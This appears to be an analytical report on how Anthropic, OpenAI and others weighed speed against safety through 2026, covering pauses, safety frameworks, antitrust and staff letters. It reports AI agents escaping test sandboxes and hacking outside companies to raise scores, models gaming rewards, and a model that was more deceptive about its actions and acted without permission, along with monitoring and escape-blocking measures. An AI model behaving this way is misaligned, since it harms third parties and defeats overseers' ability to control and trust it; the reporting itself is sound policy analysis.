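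Anthropic's limits on how customers may use its models had political consequences. The company had refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump's order followed in February 2026, as Nolan recounts. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

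The direct loss of military business looks small. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, about 1% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue for the first half of 2026. The designation could cost far more if it leads defence contractors and other cautious buyers to avoid Anthropic. Revenue still grew very rapidly, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, but the dispute may have slowed that growth.

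Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of using the prospectus to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to "pay real costs for safety." He thinks the company wants credit for its mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He also complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. A passage quoted by ABC News supports him on the passive voice. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", which leaves out whether Anthropic's leaders share those concerns.

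Mowshowitz's criticism is weaker if he means that Anthropic hid the possibility that safety would cost it money. The company disclosed the month's delay and warned that safety could slow its growth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its first page that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But this duty leaves the directors free to decide how much profit to give up. Mowshowitz's criticism is strongest on the costs Anthropic might accept in future, because the company described how safety could affect its business but committed itself to very little.

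Law and policy experts raise a similar doubt in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), saying that the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the test will come if that benefit becomes costly. The shares opened 34% above the $83 offer price on the first day of trading, so the warnings evidently did not deter investors. They may have accepted the costs of caution, or not expected them to be large.

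### Whether customers pay for care

Caution can also bring in money. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September 2026 essay that companies can compete on safety and still succeed commercially, though he has an obvious interest in this being true.

The most direct evidence comes from surveys of business customers. For *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo Ventures (2024) surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at US companies. As reasons for switching models, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. Anthropic's share of the enterprise market had doubled in a year. The percentages are too close to show that safety mattered most, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic. The survey also combined security and safety, so a buyer worried about leaks of company data would have given the same answer as one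 worried about dangerous AI.

Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) reports that businesses chose models mainly on performance and rarely changed supplier. Anthropic had by then overtaken OpenAI among businesses, with 32% of usage to OpenAI's 25%. Customers may have come to Anthropic because its models were good at writing software, and perhaps would have come even if it had been less careful.

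Anthropic's growth doesn't show how much trust is worth to an AI company, because trust and product quality changed at the same time. When growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz blamed models that were weaker than competitors', concerns about how Fable handles data, and possibly the season. To isolate the value of trust, researchers would need to compare similar models from companies with different safety records, or follow customers after an incident that didn't affect the product.

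A stronger argument is that carelessness can be expensive. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, according to EconoTimes, that a harmful event could bring lawsuits and regulatory action, damage its reputation and drive customers away. It also received bad publicity recently, when Philadelphia police officials said that one of its models had submitted a false tip in a murder investigation in July 2026. But avoiding a loss differs from earning a premium, and the savings from a precaution depend on how likely an accident was without it, which is usually the hardest thing to estimate.

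Some customers prefer less caution. Kreps told ABC News that Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models much more guarded, and she wondered whether they would reconsider as they face Chinese open models that will probably answer anything. A biologist whose question Fable 5 refuses can immediately try another model. Customers can't see most internal precautions, so a company will probably gain more trust from the ones they can check, such as the security of their own data, than from those that mainly protect the public.

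## How AI companies have decided when speed and caution conflicted

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working early version of its chatbot Claude but decided not to release it. The company wanted to test it for longer and was afraid of setting off a race. OpenAI started the race anyway by launching ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first and may have delayed the race by only a few months.

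Google had also given the public very little access to its chatbot, LaMDA, partly because false answers could damage the company's reputation. Weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced a competitor named Bard. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

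Anthropic faced another such choice in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release and competitors were rushing out their own models. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior members of the safety team warned Amodei that without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help make biological weapons. Anthropic released the model before the end of the month, so any delay was short.

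### Clauses about rivals in safety frameworks

A developer publishes its safety framework without knowing what its competitors will do, so a strict framework may commit it to precautions that nobody else takes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks to give themselves more flexibility.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, having previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that under the revision OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure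 the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival.

The clause makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company prevents little by withholding its own. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a second model that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger from the first. The clause also means that the least careful company can lead others to loosen their rules, although OpenAI's conditions limit how far.

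Anthropic went further in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions required Anthropic to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's safety measures. Firstpost reported that the new version drops this requirement. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that commitments to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Security Careers Help sums up the new policy as a promise to do at least as well as competitors, and perhaps to slow down if Anthropic is ahead and the danger looks serious.

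Kaplan's first claim is too strong if Gan's model is roughly right. In that model, a developer that slows down alone still makes catastrophe less likely, but it gives up almost all chance of winning, so a company has a clear reason not to promise to do it.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's framework still committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the "critical" level until it had worked out further safeguards. Anthropic had no such rule by then, but both companies paused part of their training that summer.

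### Claude Mythos and the call for a pause

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit hidden security flaws. Some had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Goldstein (2026) writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the model could find more than ten thousand flaws. Criminals with such a model could have attacked many systems before their owners could repair them.

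Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that could use it for defence, and made nothing comparable generally available until it released Fable 5 in June. It therefore gave up about two months of general sales. But its own staff kept using Mythos Preview, so the restriction probably slowed its research very little.

The announcement also pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper, according to Axios. Goldstein recounts that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July the government had stepped in twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models. A developer that publicises its model's dangers may lose some control over when it can sell the next one.

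On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay about AI that could design its own successors. The essay argued that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic also said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In its view, a pause would work only if several well-funded developers in more than one country stopped on the same terms and could check each other. They would also need to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

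Anthropic admitted that this would be hard. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Governments also needed decades to build the inspection systems behind nuclear treaties. Goldstein adds China as another obstacle, which the essay never names.

The call required no sacrifice from Anthropic at the time, because its conditions were far from being met. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted the call was sincere and put the chance of a slowdown at zero. The article points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares only days earlier, and that sceptics can read its warnings as a business strategy. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, responded the following week with a similar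 proposal for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported.

### OpenAI stops part of its training

In July OpenAI had a more urgent reason to slow down. During a cybersecurity test, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a locked environment and reached the internet. They then broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on the test. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability.

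According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement dated 18 August, the company responded to the break-in by immediately halting frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. Some of this work resumed fairly soon under tighter controls. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

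OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that ongoing monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The classifiers that Anthropic described in January 2026 need far less, but they check conversations with customers, while OpenAI's monitors investigate long sequences of actions by models that can use tools.

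OpenAI also made pausing suspicious activity a routine procedure. The company aims for its monitors to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding such activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Arnold wanted engineers to regard readiness to stop as one of their main duties, and this rule gives them that duty without requiring them to persuade an executive first. The rule covers only individual runs, and the leadership still decides whether to pause a whole generation of models.

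OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing for similar developments elsewhere. But OpenAI's statement lists the break-in as one of two reasons for the changes, and Fortune notes that the company had never paused development over safety before. The break-in clearly influenced the changes, even if Astra would have forced some of them anyway.

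OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its finding about the model's cyber capability. Later that month it disclosed that agents had again exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

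On 28 September OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was also more deceptive about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking users for permission, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Tests before release led to the decision, and the model had not been involved in any accident outside the company. OpenAI chose to work on making later models safer instead.

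### What Anthropic stopped, before and after its incidents

Anthropic began checking its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, because an outside testing company had left internet access open by mistake. Days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

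Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It had also paused the riskier part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a classifier to block escape attempts. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some was still waiting for manual review by staff.

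In early April, almost four months before it reported any incident, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. News reports often mentioned this transfer alongside the training pause, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) does. Anthropic's security team had concluded that the danger was growing faster than the company's defences, because Mythos was valuable enough to attract skilled attackers and staff were using many more AI agents. Some researchers also moved to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers were away for two and a half months on average, Anthropic gave up about 31 engineer-years of product work.

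Anthropic had also slowed its training before the summer. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model was gaming its rewards. In April it paused all changes to its training environments for about a month. These environments are automatically scored tasks on which a model practises, and staff had been producing new ones faster than the company could check them. During the pause, staff found problems in over 10% of the environments in use, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating and tasks that did not work at all.

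An experiment suggests why this mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm the freeze prevented, because most environments in normal training are sound. It still shows that spending a month repairing environments, unlike waiting a month, could make the resulting model safer.

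### Could the companies afford to stop?

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training (February) | Staff saw the model gaming its rewards |
| Anthropic freezes its training environments for a month (April) | Faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them |
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers (April) | Its security team expected stronger attacks |
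| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview (April) | The model was very good at hacking |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (summer) | Its agents had broken into other companies, and Astra might be "critical" |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training for several weeks (summer) | Its models had broken into real systems |
| OpenAI pauses training its most advanced models (September) | Its agents had again exceeded their instructions |
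| OpenAI abandons GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did badly in safety tests |

Developers are sometimes careful before anything has gone wrong in public, since five of these eight decisions did not depend on an accident outside the company. However, four of the five were Anthropic's, and most of the evidence for them comes from a statement it published when it needed to defend its record. The three pauses in training new frontier models that outsiders noticed most all followed incidents. OpenAI's executives had also dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins, according to a New York Times report that Basu (2026) summarises in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

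A company has less to lose by pausing after an incident. Customers, officials and staff all want to see a response, so a company that carried on might lose more than one that stopped, and its rivals are likely to be under the same pressure. A company that would pause then might still ignore a private warning from its own researchers, because there would be no such pressure to act and nobody else could see the reason for the loss it would take by pausing.

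Neither company suffered any obvious lasting damage from its pause. Anthropic's revenue kept growing rapidly in the quarter that included its pause. By METR's measure, even a complete stop of two weeks would have put OpenAI only slightly behind its rivals, and it stopped only part of its work. Both companies lost training time in the same summer, so each gained less on the other than it would have if only its rival had paused.

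A longer pause, or a pause by one company while the other carried on, would be a harder test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes two companies competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. If he is right, the companies delayed their work without getting the full benefit of the extra time.

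### The case for staying at the frontier

Both companies justify their speed partly by arguing that a careful developer has to stay at the frontier to influence how AI turns out. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Other companies will build very powerful AI whether or not this one does.
2. A company at the frontier can study the most dangerous models, set an example that others copy, and get a hearing from governments.
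3. A company that falls behind loses these advantages, and a less careful one takes its place.
4. A careful company should therefore keep up, even though it adds to the race.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that OpenAI came to believe around 2017 that progress depended on computing power, and that it could be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI only by obtaining much more of it. The company now focuses on automating AI research because it sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier. He also argues that some of the main advances in safety, such as training on human feedback, came out of general progress in AI, and that defenders will need powerful models to protect infrastructure against dangerous AI. He considers this need for defence the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, but not an excuse for recklessness.

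Anthropic made a similar argument in June. It wrote that one company pausing alone would "change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a better way to decide what to do. Anthropic's experience in 2022 fits the first part of this claim, since ChatGPT started the race that Anthropic had hoped to avoid.

Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. The usual objection is that this reasoning justifies racing for every company, though at most one can be the most careful. A company is also a poor judge of its own carefulness when its revenue and the value of its staff's shares depend on the answer.

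The first premise also assumes that the rivals' speed is fixed. In Gan's model, a third competitor makes the other two speed up, so a careful company that joins the race has to do enough good to offset this. The model assumes all developers are equally careful, so it leaves out any good a more careful one might do.

Another weakness is that the argument includes no condition for stopping. It applies equally to each new model, and however dangerous the models become, a company can always gain more influence by staying. A company can fix this only by naming in advance the conditions under which it would give up its place. Anthropic's old duty to pause came close to this, but the company removed it because of competition.

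Some evidence suggests that being at the frontier brings influence. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, quickly agreed in public (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). The head of a company with weak models would hardly have got that response. Giansiracusa had said three months earlier that Musk would never slow down, and Musk had now at least endorsed the idea. But agreeing in a social media post is much easier than delaying a model.

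The argument is a better reason to keep up with the leader than to lead. A company slightly behind can still study very capable models and talk to governments, and it is less likely to set the pace for everyone else. In Gan's model, a three-month lag only slightly reduces a developer's chance of commercial leadership, so a careful company could probably delay that long without losing the influence it says it needs.

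### Proposals for a common rule

A rule that applied to every developer would let any one of them slow down without falling behind the others, and by September 2026 the leaders of the main companies were asking for one. A few weeks earlier, more than a thousand employees had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government for help with such a rule.

Pachocki wrote in an essay on 6 September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He proposed turning voluntary safety frameworks into widely mandated safety bars, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until those existed, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the essay came three days after OpenAI released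 GPT-6 Astra. On the day of the essay, OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work.

In January, Amodei argued that a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. In his September essay, he wrote that recent months had convinced him otherwise. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he proposed that every developer let outside evaluators work inside the company and verify its safety practices. Democratic countries would then coordinate on standards, perhaps through regulation. He thought a slowdown would probably also need the cooperation of authoritarian governments.

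Some critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the largest companies. Amodei had earlier proposed letting the federal government block models that fail independent safety tests, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing the approval process for cheaper copies of their own drugs. The objection has some force against expensive tests that every developer must pass, since small companies can least afford them, but less against a limit on how fast the most capable models improve, which would mostly restrict the companies asking for it.

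### The White House accord

The US government preferred voluntary measures. According to Fortune (2026), the leading companies agreed in August to let the government review frontier models, but the government kept the details of the agreement secret, including which models it covers. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company is keeping to the agreement.

On 29 September President Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. Each company promised to set up internal controls and hire an independent auditor to check that they work. A committee of its board would read the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed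 accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The accord spreads the cost of auditing fairly evenly among its signatories, so none of them falls far behind the others by complying. But it does not limit how fast they may develop AI, and Gan's model predicts that such audits would make development safer without slowing the race. Some signatories were already doing part of what they promised. Trump also said that day that he would never stifle the technology, and that he saw little reason to cooperate with China while the United States was ahead. The week before, the two countries had agreed only to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

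Basu writes that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger. The accord's text does allow for its steps to become law later.

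### Why companies cannot simply agree to pause

Competitors who want a common rule might be expected to write one themselves. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) offers a design:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
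5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

A joint pause by AI companies could be illegal in the United States because it is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop making and selling something. Felstead explains that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them.

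The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract that lets the same auditor decide when to call a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, though one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market. A formal pact among the companies is the riskiest. Inspections and penalties make rivals trust a pact more, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

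Safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the law. Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. Anthropic probably had this problem in mind when it asked in August for a mechanism that was "lawful, verifiable, effective".

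In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back without signing an agreement because each can see what the other is doing. This suggests that AI developers could do the same if they publicly disclosed their largest training runs and their pauses. Since each would decide alone, they would run less legal risk than if they made an agreement. The restraint would last only while each company could trust the other's disclosures.

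Felstead considers an act of Congress the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also help by explaining in their guidelines which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies, because they might use it to hide ordinary collusion.

### Bills before Congress

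By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three main bills on frontier AI, as the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would affect the AI race differently.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so developers could still compete by doing less on safety than their rivals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Every company would face the same requirement at release, but a developer could still race to build models for its own use. The SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm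 third parties in unintended ways. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so it is the closest of the three to the common rule in Gan's model.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, and models could handle tasks 32 times as long as when the bill passed.

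## What employees say and do

A developer's leaders can set its pace only if enough of the staff cooperate. Many employees hold shares and earn promotion through visible output, which in theory gives them reason to favour speed. Since 2023, staff have threatened to leave OpenAI together, resigned over safety and asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown. Some of this fits the theory, but people's motives are hard to establish, and a letter or a resignation is weak evidence of how carefully anyone works from day to day.

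### The letter that brought Altman back

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Within three days, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and Altman was back within five days of his dismissal.

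OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought about safety. Investors were about to buy employees' shares in a sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Employees had other reasons to sign the letter. Many were loyal to Altman, and they had reason to distrust the board because it had barely explained its decision. They also feared for the company. According to the letter, the board had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Threatening to leave carried little risk because Microsoft had offered everyone a job, and refusing to sign became awkward once most colleagues had signed. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign and did not want to work for Microsoft.

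If money was the main motive, staff with many shares to sell should have been more likely to sign than recent recruits. Nobody has published figures that would test this, and because more than nine in ten people signed, the two groups can't have differed much.

Signing the letter did not clearly mean favoring speed either. Jan Leike, who ran much of OpenAI's long-term safety research, publicly called on the board to resign. A law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it.

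It is stronger evidence of how much power staff have. A board that dismissed a chief executive to slow development would face the same threat, and the staff could carry on the work elsewhere. For this reason, Arnold's plan for careful development needs engineers who are ready to stop.

### The price of criticising OpenAI

Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The team studied how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike's account matches the theory that work with measurable results crowds out work without them. But the head of any team that loses out on resources may feel the same way, and outsiders couldn't check how much computing power his team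 received. He joined Anthropic later that month.

Also in May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke it, could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company released former staff from the agreements. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had barred criticism, and said it wouldn't enforce them.

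Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign away his right to criticize OpenAI. He risked losing shares that The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He kept them, but he couldn't have known he would when he refused. Most people would find it hard to give up that much for the right to complain, so the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is very weak evidence that they were satisfied with its safety work.

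In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. In 2025, California passed SB 53, which protects some staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

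### Resignations in 2025 and 2026

Departing staff kept issuing warnings after OpenAI dropped the agreements. In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had just left the company, wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

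Some departures that news reports group with these are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, also left in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the company. But he gave no example, and as Gizmodo points out, the danger he described was vague and extended well beyond AI. TheWrap lists the abrupt departure in July of Chloe Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, among the warning signs, but gives no reason for it.

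Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but felt they had to get there first because no rival would be as responsible.

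Coxon gave up his equity by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees must stay six months before any shares vest, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. He is therefore unlikely to have been trying to raise the value of his own holdings, a motive sceptics often suspect when AI researchers describe their products as dangerous. Staff who leave after several years keep their vested shares, so they give up a smaller fraction of what they own.

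His resignation is better evidence of what he expected Anthropic to do than of what it had done. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he thought it would eventually have to, because a company under pressure to race must "cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help staff justify pressing ahead.

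Two Anthropic employees who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He attributed the continued work to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

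If Marks is right, the people with the largest shareholdings are often the most worried, so owning shares evidently doesn't stop people from seeing the danger. It could still affect what they do about it. Someone with $50 million in shares may put the risk at 10% and still oppose a delay by her own company, if she thinks its rivals would carry on and the delay would lower the risk by only a fraction of a percentage point.

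Doubts were also spreading among people who build the models. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, who wrote hours before Coxon's post that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. He was unsure of the answer. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside the company about how fast it could safely go.

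### More than a thousand signatures

By then, many more employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter of 28 July. The signatories say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warn that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace. They don't ask any company to stop alone, because they think competition strongly discourages companies and countries from slowing down by themselves.

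Frontier lab employees who signed an open letter agreed on preparing for a slowdown, but not on whether to have one. In statements that Mowshowitz collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI says he doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Mowshowitz praises the letter for being as explicit as it could be without losing important signatories.

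Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, thinks the statement plays down the danger. He compares AI to a bridge, which he argues would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of disaster was 2–20% or over 90%. Because the wording is mild, the number of signatures only measures support for having the option to slow down, and it includes people who would oppose using that option.

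The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* on the day the letter came out. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The researcher Andrew Trask counted again that evening and compared his count with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

| Company | Signatories on the saved list | Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed (Trask) |
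|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and Trask's figure for Google is far smaller than Google's whole workforce, even though some signatories work outside DeepMind. Dividing by the number of researchers alone would also be misleading, because the signatories include recruiters and sales staff.

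Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. Anthropic may attract more people who worry about AI, or make its staff more worried once they arrive. Its employees may also have found it easier to sign because their chief executive and several co-founders had. The 90% who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter or disliked public statements in general.

Signing took little courage at either company, because both endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. About a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names. The programmer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324, so at least 85% of the signatories had signed by the end of the first day. The organisers had probably collected most of the names through colleagues beforehand, which would favour people whose friends were already concerned.

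Some signatories do work that a slowdown would affect, including several people who work on pre-training at OpenAI and the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". He could sign in a minute, whereas working more slowly himself might lose him a promotion and make little difference if his colleagues kept working at the same pace.

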